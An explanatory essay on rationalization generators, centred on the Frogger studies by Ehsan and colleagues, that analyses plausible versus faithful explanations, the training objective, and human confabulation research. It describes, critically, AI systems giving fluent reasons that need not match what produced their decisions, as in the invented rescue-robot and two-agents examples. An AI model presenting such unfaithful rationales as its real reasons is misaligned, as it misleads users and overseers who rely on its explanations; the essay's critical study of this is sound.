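# Rationalization generators: AI explanations trained to sound human

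## What is a rationalization generator?

A rationalization generator is a machine-learning model that generates reasons, in ordinary language, for decisions made by another system or another part of the same system. It learns from people's justifications of their own decisions, and its training does not require the reasons it generates to be the ones that produced the decision. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and the University of Kentucky introduced the idea in 2017 and tested it on a program that plays Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog must cross lanes of traffic and then a river on floating logs.

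*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) includes a sample of such a model's output. The frog moves right, and the accompanying sentence begins "I had cars to the left and in front of me" and concludes that the frog had to move right to avoid them. Most people watching the game would accept that. Anyone can check where the cars are by looking at the screen. But the sentence also includes a causal claim, that the frog went right because of the cars, and checking that requires knowing how the program picks its moves.

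### How the frog came to move right

The program is an agent, which means it observes a situation and chooses what to do. The situation, called the state, is the layout of cars and logs and the position of the frog. The available actions are steps in the four directions. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The agent learned its policy through reinforcement learning instead of having a person write it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to higher rewards.

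The variety used here, tabular Q-learning, keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The number estimates the total reward to expect from taking a in s and playing well afterwards. After every move during training, the algorithm corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. α sets the size of the correction, and γ makes later rewards count for less. After training, the agent's policy is to look up the current state and take the action with the largest number. An accurate answer to "why right?" would therefore resemble a possible explanation that *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) gives for such agents: "the action had the highest Q value given this state".

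The cars may well be part of why the agent moved right. If going up or left on boards like this one led to collisions in training, the table's entries for those moves are low and the agent picks "right", so the generated sentence is close to the truth. But the generator's input doesn't include the table, only the board, the frog's position, the latest move and the number of lives left. Ehsan and colleagues describe this as translating the agent's "internal state" into language, but they mean the state of the game, not the numbers the agent used to choose. The generator would receive the same input if an agent with a quite different policy, or a person with a joystick, made the same move on the same board.

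Their examples show this. They trained two versions of the generator. The one that produced the sentence about cars received only a 7-by-7 window around the frog. The other received the whole screen and produced a different reason for the same action: moving right put the frog nearer the centre, where it had more time to react to a car from either side. Nothing about the agent explains the difference. And since the agent could learn the game from a limited window, a generator with the whole screen could in principle mention a truck that the agent never observed.

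Sentences like these are post-hoc explanations, which a separate process produces after the decision. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes post-hoc methods as explaining a decision without following the reasoning that led to it. The review also covers agents that store their beliefs and goals as explicit symbols and log them. If such an agent opens a window "because it believed someone was outside", the explanation refers to a logged belief that the program used to choose the action. The review classes model-free reinforcement learners, including Q-learning agents, as reactive, meaning that they respond to each state as it comes and hold no model of the world. The frog's "I needed to" has the same grammar as the explanation about the window, but the frog's program stores no need that the phrase could refer to.

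### The definition, and why the name changed

In their 2017 paper, Ehsan and colleagues define rationalization as producing an explanation of an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". They distinguish this from explanation in the strict sense, which they say implies an accurate account of how the decision was made. A rationalization aims to give the explanation a person would most likely have offered if they had been controlling the agent, and it need not represent the algorithm's decision process.

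They do add one modest requirement, that a rationalization give "some amount of insight into what the agent is doing". They test the generator by checking whether its words fit the current situation in the game, which suggests that this is what they mean by insight. A sentence about cars passes if there are cars on the board, even if the cars had nothing to do with why the frog moved.

Two years later, the same group had replaced "rationalization" with "rationale generation". Ehsan and colleagues explain that "rationalization" can suggest making excuses, often for something controversial. They also wanted a term that placed agency with the person who receives and interprets the words rather than with the machine that produces them. The second reason is more interesting because it makes the rationale (a natural-language statement of reasons for a decision) something readers use to form their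 own judgement, whereas "rationalization" suggests an agent defending itself.

The method and definition stayed much the same under the new name, but the claim became, if anything, stronger. The earlier paper promised insight into *what* the agent is doing. The later one says that rationales may not reveal the true decision process but still provide insight into *why* the agent made a decision, which is much harder to achieve with a generator that receives the board and the move.

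### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately describes what produced the decision. Researchers in language processing commonly cite Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) for this distinction, although Jacovi and Goldberg credit it to earlier writers. They complained that their colleagues kept confusing the two properties.

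It is easy to have either one alone. Suppose a library has a program that decides which returned books need repair. In the training data most of the damaged books came from one badly bound batch, with barcodes that all begin with 7, and the program has learned to look at the barcode and nothing else. A book from that batch comes back with a torn spine, and the program sends it for repair. "The spine is torn" is plausible and unfaithful: mend the spine, and the program still sends the book for repair. "The barcode begins with 7" is faithful, and a librarian would take it for a bug. (It is a bug, which is why the librarian needs to hear about it.)

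Now suppose a sound book from the same batch comes back, and the program sends it for repair too. A generator trained on librarians' notes could still write a convincing explanation about ageing glue. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is about a prediction, regardless of whether the model was right or the interpretation is faithful.

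Jacovi and Goldberg mention rationalization generators almost by name, giving the example of an extra component that learns from textual explanations to write its own explanation of a model's decision. They write that plausibility dominates in this case and that nothing guarantees faithfulness. To illustrate the harm, they describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for that judge.

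Jacovi and Goldberg argue that we can't find out whether an explanation is faithful by asking readers or by seeing whether it helps them. To show why, they invent a system that highlights words in a text, supposedly to show what mattered to a model's decision. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, though no highlight has anything to do with how the model works. Usefulness is therefore a separate property, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists utility beside plausibility and faithfulness.

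Faithfulness is also hard to test in other ways. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many published tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method that explains two identically behaving models differently must be unfaithful. A generator whose only inputs are the state and the action passes this test automatically, because it uses no information from inside either model. Passing therefore seems to show little about faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg observe that researchers mostly use such tests to show that a method fails.

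They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so every method would fail a strict standard. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and on which inputs. In the frog's case, a rationale about cars might agree with the Q-table on most boards simply because cars are what usually kills frogs. The rationale would then be partly faithful, through a correlation that nobody designed or checked.

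Much newer tools have the same gap. Natural language autoencoders describe a language model's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute) in English, and they are rewarded in training if a second network can rebuild the activations from the description. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

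### The precursor in expert systems

Programmers were separating explanations from reasoning well before neural networks wrote explanations. Expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists, at first produced explanations by replaying their own steps. The standard example is MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing infectious diseases. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Diez, 2004) reports that if MYCIN had concluded that an organism was pneumococcus and the user typed "HOW?", it displayed the rules that had led to that conclusion, translated into English. Such a trace is about as faithful as an explanation can be, but it is hard for a doctor to follow when the chain of rules is long.

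In *Reconstructive Explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1989) proposed treating explanation as a problem in its own right. They developed this into a computational model in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992). They argued that traces suit the engineers who maintain a system, while explanations that work for its users often have to reorganize the line of reasoning substantially and add further knowledge. In *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, Wick (1994) distinguished the line of reasoning, which the system followed, from the line of explanation, which a separate process builds by "reconstructing plausible connections" between elements of the reasoning. He suggested that if the real method is too complicated for a particular user, the explainer could substitute one that is easier to understand. He based this approach on human experts, who remember only part of how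 they solved a problem and fill in the rest from textbook knowledge. The 2017 Frogger paper started from a similar observation about people.

In Wick and Thompson's prototype, REX, the explanation still depended partly on what the expert system had done. The system passed on clues about its reasoning, a filter selected some of them, and the explainer searched a separate body of knowledge for concepts that would justify those clues. This kind of dependence, where changing the decision process changes the explanation or the other way round, is called a coupling, and REX's operators could choose how tight to make it.

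Kühn and Birk's *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (1993) describes RIETO, a tool that explains plans for machining metal parts without using the planner's trace, the record of how it produced the plan. When a user asks why a plan specifies some value, RIETO collects the rules in its knowledge base that bear on that value, keeps those that apply to the job and agree with the plan, and presents the most specific one. For example, it explains a cutting insert of size 15 with the rule that cuts with a medium chip section should use a square insert of that size, though the planner may have arrived at 15 in some other way.

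Kühn and Birk consider whether RIETO deceives users by ignoring the planner's trace. They concede the point for developers, who must see what the system really did. End users, in their view, mostly want to know whether the plan is any good, so an explainer that reasons afresh from everything known about lathes serves them better than one biased towards the planner's answer. This defence is respectable, but it depends on the fact that RIETO checks the plan independently. When no rule supports the plan, RIETO reports that it cannot justify the value and lists the rules that favour another. The Frogger generator also ignores the trace, but the defence does not cover it, because it is designed to produce a plausible rationale for *any* action the agent takes and has no comparable step at which a move could turn out to be unjustified.

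### Other things called rationales

In much of the language-processing literature, a rationale is a set of words picked out of the input, such as the phrases that show a film review is negative. Sun calls these highlight explanations and distinguishes them from free-text ones. An experimenter can delete the highlighted words from the input and see whether the model's confidence drops, or keep only those words and see whether the model gives the same answer. An experimenter can't run these tests directly on the frog's sentence, because it was never part of the agent's input.

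Some researchers also use "rationalization" to mean giving a language model the correct label and having it write reasons that lead to that label, usually to make training data. These reasons need not be about any decision the model made.

Free-text explainers also differ in what comes first. In the order that Sun calls predict-then-explain, a model draws an answer y from an input x, and then an explanation z from both:

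y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)

The Frogger generator fits this pattern, with the state as x, the agent's move as y, and separate programs to choose the move and explain it. Explain-then-predict reverses the order, so the answer depends on the explanation. In what Sun calls self-rationalization, one model learns to produce both. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model also writes out its steps before its answer. An explanation that comes first can affect the answer, but the network can still base its answer on something other than its stated reasons.

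## How were the first ones built?

To learn how people justify moves in Frogger, a network needs examples of their explanations, each matched to the move and the board at the time. No such dataset existed, so Ehsan and colleagues made one for their 2017 paper and another for their 2019 paper, using a quite different method.

### Twelve players and a grammar

For the 2017 system, twelve people from three continents played Frogger and said what they were thinking as they played. Each player then uploaded the video to an online transcription service and matched the transcribed sentences to particular moves. The result was a think-aloud corpus, which consists of recordings of people explaining their actions while they do a task, matched to the relevant states and actions. It contained 225 move-utterance pairs.

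The 225 pairs are very few by the standards of machine translation, the technique the team wanted to borrow. The Frogger generator is based on a model described in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015). Luong, Pham and Manning trained that model on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences. So Ehsan and colleagues used their 225 pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that produce sentences resembling the players' own. The choice of rule depends on the state before the move (s), the action (a) and the state after the move (s′). A state is the frog's coordinates and the layout of the grid. In an invented example, a rule for stepping up into an empty lane might produce several variants of "the way ahead was clear".

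The grammar also let the team score the generated sentences. A generated sentence can make sense without matching anything a player said, so the team used the grammar to find the rule most likely to have produced the sentence and check whether that rule applied to the board and move in question.

They ran the grammar over every possible combination of s, a and s′, grouped the results by rule, and set aside 20% of each group for testing. They duplicated the rest until each rule had 1,000 training examples. In the copies, they replaced 30% of the map rows in both s and s′ with a dummy value, which makes it harder for a network to memorise whole boards. They used three maps, on which cars filled 25%, 50% or 75% of the lower part and logs filled the same share of the upper part.

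Ehsan and colleagues remark that one can see the network's job as "learning to reproduce the grammar". I think this is the most informative sentence in the paper about what the system does.

The grammar's rules use the board, the move and its outcome, but not any agent's policy. Since the team covered every possible combination, the corpus presumably contains reasons for moves that no competent player would make. Because the outcome, s′, helps select the rule, a rationale can depend on a result the agent could not have known when it chose the move.

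### Sixty players and a ten-second pause

For the 2019 system, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues dropped the grammar and used only training text that came from players. They did so because writing a grammar takes a lot of skilled work, as they explain in *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, a shorter account of the system.

The team recruited 60 people through TurkPrime, a service built on Amazon's crowdsourcing marketplace. After a tutorial, the recruits played a modified Frogger that paused for ten seconds after every move, though they could shorten or extend the pause. During each pause, the microphone switched on, the player explained the move just made, and speech-recognition software transcribed the explanation. Players could correct the transcript right away. After watching 14 test players repeat the same move for the same reason, the team had also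 added a "redo" button that let players reuse an explanation. At the end, players stepped through a replay of the game and edited their explanations again.

Sessions averaged about 36 minutes, and the 60 players produced over 2,000 samples, roughly 33 each. Having players edit their own text was meant to make it usable without cleaning by the researchers, who did none.

In one of the system's rationales for moving down, the frog has to make sure that "the laws are aligned" before jumping. In another, a "law" drifts to the right of the screen. These "laws" are surely logs. Most likely, the speech recogniser misheard the word, some players missed the mistake, and the network learned it from the transcripts.

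The pause came after the move, so players explained their choice with its result already on the screen. In the shorter account, each explanation is paired with an image of the game "when the explanations were made", which suggests that the generator learned from the board after the move. If so, its main input was a board that the player had not yet seen when choosing.

### From a board to a sentence

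Both systems translate the board into words as if it were a sentence in a foreign language. In the 2019 version, each square becomes a symbol for whatever occupies it, such as a car or a log, and the program joins these symbols to the rest of the input. According to the shorter account, the string is 261 symbols long, drawn from a vocabulary of 491, and the generator has a vocabulary of 1,104 words for its explanations.

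The translator is an encoder-decoder network, a neural network that reads one sequence and writes another. Its first half, the encoder, processes the input one symbol at a time and maintains a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each new symbol changes the list:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the symbol at step t, h_{t−1} is the hidden state after the previous step, and f is a function the network learns. After the network reads the last symbol, its hidden state can depend on everything on the board.

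The second half, the decoder, starts from the encoder's result and produces the sentence word by word. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The program picks one and feeds it back in before the next step. If x is the whole input and u is an utterance of m words, the probability of the utterance is

p(u | x) = p(u₁ | x) · p(u₂ | u₁, x) · … · p(u_m | u₁, …, u_{m−1}, x)

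After "I had cars to the", the word "left" should get a high probability on boards with cars to the left, because players tended to use it on those boards.

In the plainest version of this design, the decoder receives only the encoder's final hidden state, so one list of numbers has to stand for the whole board. Attention removes that restriction by keeping the encoder's hidden state from every step. Before producing each word, the decoder scores those stored states against its own current state and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then computes a weighted average:

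c_t = a_t(1) h_1 + a_t(2) h_2 + … + a_t(n) h_n

The weight a_t(i) determines how much the i-th part of the input contributes to the word at step t. When the next word is likely to name an obstacle, the weights can be larger for the squares around the frog. They show only which squares influenced the generator's choice of words, not what the agent was responding to.

The 2017 network had two layers of long short-term memory (LSTM) units with a hidden size of 300, and the team trained it for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. The 2019 network used gated recurrent units (GRUs) with a hidden size of 256, and the team trained it for 100 epochs. Both units have gates, learned multipliers that control how much of the old hidden state the unit keeps at each step. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and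 colleagues, 2014) introduced the GRU as a simpler relative of the LSTM, with two gates instead of four. Ehsan and colleagues chose the GRU because they had little data.

### A window or the whole board

The 2019 generator has two versions. The focused view gets the 7-by-7 window, and the complete view gets the entire board. Ehsan and colleagues chose the window because their Q-learner needed no more than that to play well.

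For the same step up, the focused view produced a sentence beginning "The path in front of me was clear", while the complete view produced one about "making sure that the truck won't hit me". Ehsan and colleagues intended the focused view to produce short, local reasons and the complete view to produce more detailed, forward-looking ones, which readers mostly preferred. The planning appears only in the wording of the explanation, so it doesn't show that the second frog planned better.

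The two configurations also differed in training noise. In the complete-view configuration, each square had a 20% chance of being replaced with a dummy value during training, to keep the network from learning accidental patterns. The focused-view configuration had no such noise. This could explain some of the difference in style, and the published examples aren't enough to separate the effect of the noise from that of the view.

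Looking back on the project, Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, write that the focused view "accurately reflects what the agent is considering", while they expected the complete view to use information that the algorithm was not considering. (They also recall that the 2017 generator had the 7-by-7 window. The 2017 paper itself describes the input as coordinates and the layout of the grid.)

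The claim about the focused view is too strong. The window contains the 49 squares the agent receives as input, but a Q-table entry doesn't record which of them made its value high or low. Giving the generator the same window is an improvement if the aim is accuracy, because it keeps information about distant trucks out of the generator's input. But those 49 squares may contain a car, a gap and a wall, and the generator will favour whichever of them players usually mention.

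### What the training rewards

Neither Frogger paper writes out a training objective. The translation model they build on has a standard one, which Luong and colleagues give as minimising the sum of −log p(y | x) over all the training pairs. That is the same as maximising the sum of the log-probabilities. In Frogger's terms, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this as large as possible:

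L(θ) = Σ log p_θ(u | s, a, s′)

The sum is over every recorded example, and u is what the player said. In the 2019 system, the condition is the 261-symbol string. The network scores well when it gives high probability to the players' actual words.

We can work out what a perfect score would require. Call each distinct combination of s, a and s′ a situation c. Suppose c occurs n_c times in the data, and let q(u | c) be the fraction of those times that the player said u. Grouping the examples by situation gives

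L(θ) = Σ_c n_c Σ_u q(u | c) log p_θ(u | c)

For each situation, the inner sum splits into two parts:

Σ_u q(u | c) log p_θ(u | c) = −H(q) − KL(q ‖ p_θ)

H(q) is the entropy of the players' utterances, a measure of how varied they were, and no choice of θ can change it. KL(q ‖ p_θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's distribution is from the players'. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best possible network has

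p_θ(u | c) = q(u | c)

The ideal generator produces each sentence as often as people did in that situation. If ten players made the same move on the same board and seven said they were dodging a car, it gives that reason 70% of the time. For the 2017 system, the sentences come from the grammar instead of from players. The agent's learned values, Q(s, a), which determined the move, appear in neither the objective nor its optimum.

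Real networks don't reach this optimum. With about 2,000 samples, many boards will occur only once or not at all, so the network has to extrapolate from similar ones. But the generator has no access to the Q-table, however well it is trained. Its output distribution depends only on c and θ, so any two agents that make the same move in the same situation get the same distribution of rationales.

Adding the Q-values to the input would not help with this corpus. The players never saw a Q-table, so once the board and the move are known, the Q-values add no information about what a player would say, and the best predictor of the players' words would not use them. Tying the words to the agent requires a different training target or some other link to the agent's computation, and later researchers have tried both.

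According to the shorter account of the 2019 system, rationales "do not reveal the true decision making process". The 2019 paper has "do not necessarily reveal" instead. The version without "necessarily" is closer to the mathematical result. A rationale may happen to agree with the process, but information passes between them only through the move.

Ehsan and colleagues present this independence as an advantage. Their method is "agnostic to the type of agent or how it is trained", provided that someone can convert the states and actions into strings. This is convenient for a game studio with an opaque character to explain, because nobody has to examine the character's program. Other model-agnostic methods have the same advantage. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes them as treating the agent as a black box and deriving explanations from its observed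 behaviour or from a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. Those methods learn from what the agent does, whereas the 2019 generator learned from what people did and would have been the same without the Q-learner, apart from the size of the focused window.

In the team's own user studies, for example, participants watched moves that were presented as the frog's but came from human players. The researchers fed those moves into the generator and got rationales in the usual way.

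### Two agents with one explanation

In an invented example, a frog stands with a car immediately to its left. A Q-learner assigns a value of 0.62 to moving right, 0.60 to moving up, and less to everything else, so it moves right. A second program, a script, ignores the board and moves right on every even tick of the game clock. On tick 48, its frog is on the same square of the same board, with the same number of lives, and the script also moves right.

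If 70% of players in this situation talked about getting away from the car, 20% about lining up with a gap, and 10% about something else, an ideal generator would produce those reasons in the same proportions for both programs.

For the script, the sentence about the car is false, because the script would move right on tick 48 even without the car. For the Q-learner the sentence may be true, and we could check by looking up its values for the same board without the car. Even if the car did change the Q-learner's choice, "I needed to move right" would be a strange way to describe a margin of 0.02. The generator would produce the same words if the value of moving up had been −5 and the agent had learned that moving up meant certain death.

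Suppose a sceptical reader removes the car and runs the generator on the script's move again. The explanation changes because the board has changed. The reader might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the script had been reacting to the car, when in fact it doesn't respond to the board at all.

The two programs would soon look different. The script will sooner or later move the frog into the path of a truck, and its rationales will change along with its moves. But a reader watching the game can already see the moves, and given the board and the move, a rationale adds no information about the agent's values. It can still teach a newcomer something about Frogger, such as which hazards experienced players look out for, but it would teach the same thing printed beside a human's game.

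A large language model can now do the generator's job without a corpus collected from players. For example, *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) includes a prompt that gives a model a web-browsing agent's instruction, previous actions and current observation, and asks why the agent took its "last action". Two agents with the same history would produce the same prompt, and therefore the same distribution of reasons, even if they had chosen their actions in different ways. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) describes the general problem as "plausibility is not source tracking".

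Language models can also explain an agent using more information about it. In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a language model matches a user's question to a suitable tool, which analyzes the agent's policy to identify the state variables that mattered, the expected outcomes or what the agent would have done in other circumstances. The model then puts the results into words. Such a tool could show that removing the car changes one frog program's move but not the other's.

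## Why build explanations that need not match the machine's reasons?

Ehsan and colleagues wanted explanations for people who work with machines without knowing how the machines are programmed. The 2017 paper's example is a search-and-rescue mission in which someone with no training in AI works beside a robot. If the robot fails or does something unexpected, that person will want to know why. They may then try again, have the robot trained further, or report a bug to the manufacturer.

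### The designers' case

The most obvious argument is that someone like a rescuer can't use the numbers a program uses. Besides the one-line answer about the highest Q value, Ehsan and colleagues imagine a longer one, in which the agent reports exploring many "future state-action trajectories" and picking its action by "iterative application of the Bellman update equation". A rescuer can't use that answer, but anyone can understand a sentence about cars.

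But both technical answers would fit almost any move the agent makes, so an expert wouldn't learn much from them either. The comparison also leaves out plain sentences about what made the difference, such as "it would have gone up if the lane had been clear". A non-expert can understand that sentence, and whether it is true depends on the agent's policy. The obscurity of Q-values is a good reason to explain moves in ordinary words, but not to take those words from people's justifications of their own moves.

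Ehsan and colleagues also hypothesized in 2017 that humanlike communication may bring more satisfaction, confidence and rapport, and make people more willing to use autonomous systems. They ran user studies to test parts of this hypothesis.

Ehsan and colleagues' remaining argument is speed. A person working with a robot in real time needs explanations immediately, and a trained generator can produce one for every move. In 2017 they wrote that this approach gives up "absolute accuracy". By 2019 they wrote that it gives up "an accurate view of agent decision-making", which is a greater loss.

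The argument from speed fits Frogger poorly, because the accurate information is already quick to get. The agent's values for a board are a handful of numbers in a table, which a program can read faster than a neural network can write a sentence. The argument suits agents whose decisions take many computations to analyse better.

Both papers state that rationales "may need to be supplemented" by other explanations or by visualizations if users need something deeper. The 2017 paper describes the supplement as "more accurate", and the 2019 paper describes it as "more grounded and technical".

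It is unclear how a user would know when to ask for the supplement. Suppose a rescue robot turns back at a doorway because dust on a sensor registers as a wall. A generator trained on rescuers' commentary might write that the floor beyond looked unsafe. The operator accepts this explanation and sends the team another way, and nobody cleans the sensor. The 2017 paper starts from this kind of situation, an unexpected failure that someone has to fix, and a merely plausible reason seems to help least there.

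In a Communications of the ACM news article about the 2019 system, Klaus-Robert Müller, a professor of machine learning in Berlin, says he wants explanations to help keep "cheating strategies" out of medicine and other safety-critical work. This generator can't expose such strategies because it never receives them. In the same article, Joyce Chai, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, says that the rationales don't attempt to explain the agent's underlying decision process and instead justify its actions in terms people can understand.

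### Measuring acceptance

Ehsan and colleagues wanted to find out whether people liked the rationales, but they found no established model of how people perceive agents that explain themselves. To decide what to ask, they drew on information systems research, where researchers have long studied why people do or don't adopt new tools.

The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) explains people's expectations of a technology through dimensions such as perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use. A payroll clerk who expects a new program to save an afternoon a week and take ten minutes to learn is likely to start using it. The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT) includes similar constructs, called performance expectancy and effort expectancy. Researchers in human-robot interaction had already applied such models to robots.

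Ehsan and colleagues saw two gaps in the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) and related models. These models often leave out social qualities, such as whether a system seems humanlike, and they don't allow for systems that act on their own. The researchers therefore combined some of the existing constructs with their own formative work. Their first 2019 study measured confidence, human-likeness, adequate justification and understandability.

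They measured perceptions because perceptions influence trust, and people won't adopt a system they don't trust. That is sensible if the question is whether people will use the system. But acceptance models describe people's beliefs about a tool and leave experience to correct them. A payroll clerk, for example, finds out at the end of the month whether the wages are right. A reader of rationales gets no such correction, because nothing later in the game shows whether the cars were the reason the frog moved right.

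### How well do people know their own reasons?

Ehsan and colleagues also argue from psychology. They observe that people sometimes lack full conscious access to their reasons and, when pressed, make up plausible ones. Listeners still accept these accounts as "providing some lay insight into the mind of the other". If people can communicate well enough in this way, perhaps machines can too.

The classic evidence is in a review by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), *Telling More Than We Can Know*, which includes several small experiments of their own. In one, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs, some of them chosen to prompt particular answers in a later word-association task. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the frequency of the target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Asked why they had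 given an answer, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all could still recall them. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

In another experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. No one gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. A similar study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found a preference for the right.

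In the experiment closest to Frogger, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read the description predicted that it would have increased the impact, and their predictions nearly matched the readers' reports.

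Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people asked why they did something often answer from a general theory of what usually causes such behaviour, rather than by looking inward. An outsider with the same theory would give the same answer. A rationalization generator works in much the same way.

Michael Gazzaniga describes a more dramatic case in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998). Surgeons had cut the main nerve bundle between the two halves of some patients' brains to relieve epilepsy. The left half could usually speak and controlled the right hand, while the right half could not speak and controlled the left hand. Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a snowy scene to one patient's right half and a bird's foot to the left half. The left hand then pointed to a picture of a shovel, and the right hand to a picture of a chicken. When they asked why the left hand had chosen the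 shovel, the speaking half, which had no information about the snow, answered that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

They called this talent for explanation "the interpreter". Much like the generator, it observes another system's actions and supplies reasons for them.

Healthy people can be fooled too. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they claimed in a later interview to have noticed, the total was no more than 26%.

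Independent raters, who didn't know which faces had been swapped, found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between what people said about swapped and unswapped faces. Some participants praised features that only the substituted face had, so they can't have been describing why they made their original choice. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) repeated the trick with shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea, who detected no more than a third of the swaps.

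### How strong is that evidence?

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their experiments. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions turned out no better than their subjects' reports. A cue that doubles the frequency of an answer may not be its main cause, so a student who attributed the answer to the box might have been partly right. Some shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

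In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford (2020) suggests that people who have to say which of several identical pairs of stockings is best are answering an impossible question, and that it may be rational to give and defend an implausible answer. He adds that split-brain patients can't show that ordinary people rationalize all the time. He also finds that people adjust their attitudes only slightly to fit a choice they have made, by about 1% to 13% of the rating scale in the experiments he works through.

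The point about the stockings is fair, but it doesn't easily apply to the photographs. Those participants did have a preference, and most of them then explained the opposite one. The small adjustments concern how far a choice changes people's attitudes, not whether people report their reasons correctly.

More recently, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) challenged the classic view that people have little insight into how they decide. In five studies, people chose between options with several attributes, as one does when renting a home, and then reported how they had chosen. The team fitted computational models to the choices and compared the best-fitting process with the one each person described.

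These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right when the real cause is easy to notice and seems a likely cause, as an approaching truck does. The Frogger players were therefore probably often right about why they had jumped, even though they spoke after the move. That makes their commentary better training data, but it also weakens the argument that the generator is only doing what people do, because the players could report real causes of their own moves, while the generator applies their reports to an agent whose moves may have had other causes.

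### Does the comparison carry over to machines?

Even if people's accounts of themselves are mostly guesswork, listeners may have good grounds for accepting them, because the guesses come from someone with the same kind of mind. When a colleague says she snapped at you because she had slept badly, she may be applying a general theory of how tired people behave, but you have both had a lifetime to test it. A generator applies the same sort of theory to an agent that acts on a table of Q-values. Ehsan and colleagues thought Frogger notable partly because reinforcement learners don't learn to play it as people do, which is a reason to doubt that people's reasons will fit the agent's behavior.

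A person's stated reason can also affect what the person does next. In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) replies to researchers who consider human decisions as opaque as AI systems' decisions. He argues that giving a reason often prompts people to regulate themselves so that their later thoughts and actions confirm it. If the colleague tells you that she dropped a supplier for being late, you can expect her to be strict with the next late supplier, partly because she gave you that reason. But the frog's sentence about avoiding cars has no effect on the Q-table, so if the agent goes on avoiding cars, it would have done the same with the generator switched off.

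Peters thinks that overlooking this leads people to underestimate how transparent human decisions are and to build AI explanations that may mislead, because readers expect a speaker to live up to a stated reason. It is unclear how strongly stating a reason commits someone to acting on it. If the effect is as small as the attitude changes that Stafford lists, the commitment is weak. But people also have reputations to protect, and a rating scale doesn't measure the embarrassment of being caught in an inconsistency.

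You can also ask your colleague whether she would have kept the supplier if the price had been lower, and hold her to the answer. The Frogger generator produces one sentence per move and can't answer questions. A language model in its place could answer any number of them, but without information about the agent's policy, its answers would come from the same general theory as the original explanation.

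Choice blindness experiments show that asking people for their reasons has limits, since participants fluently explained choosing faces they had rejected. But some answers fitted only the original choice, as when someone praised a woman's smile although the woman in the substituted photograph was solemn. Those explanations drew in part on the actual decision. In Frogger, the generator receives no information about the decision except the move.

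An engineer could make an agent consult its earlier rationales before acting, or give the text generator access to the agent's policy. But a separate generator has neither link to the agent unless somebody builds it.

### Could a made-up reason still be useful?

*Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) argues that rationalization, which psychologists usually treat as a failing, is often useful. Much behaviour comes from instinct, habit and social norms, which contain hard-won information that is not stored as beliefs. In Cushman's example, an infant pulls back from a high edge by instinct, with no belief that heights are dangerous. If the infant then makes up that belief to explain the retreat, and adopts it, the result is what Cushman calls a useful fiction, because the belief is true about heights even though it was not why the infant moved.

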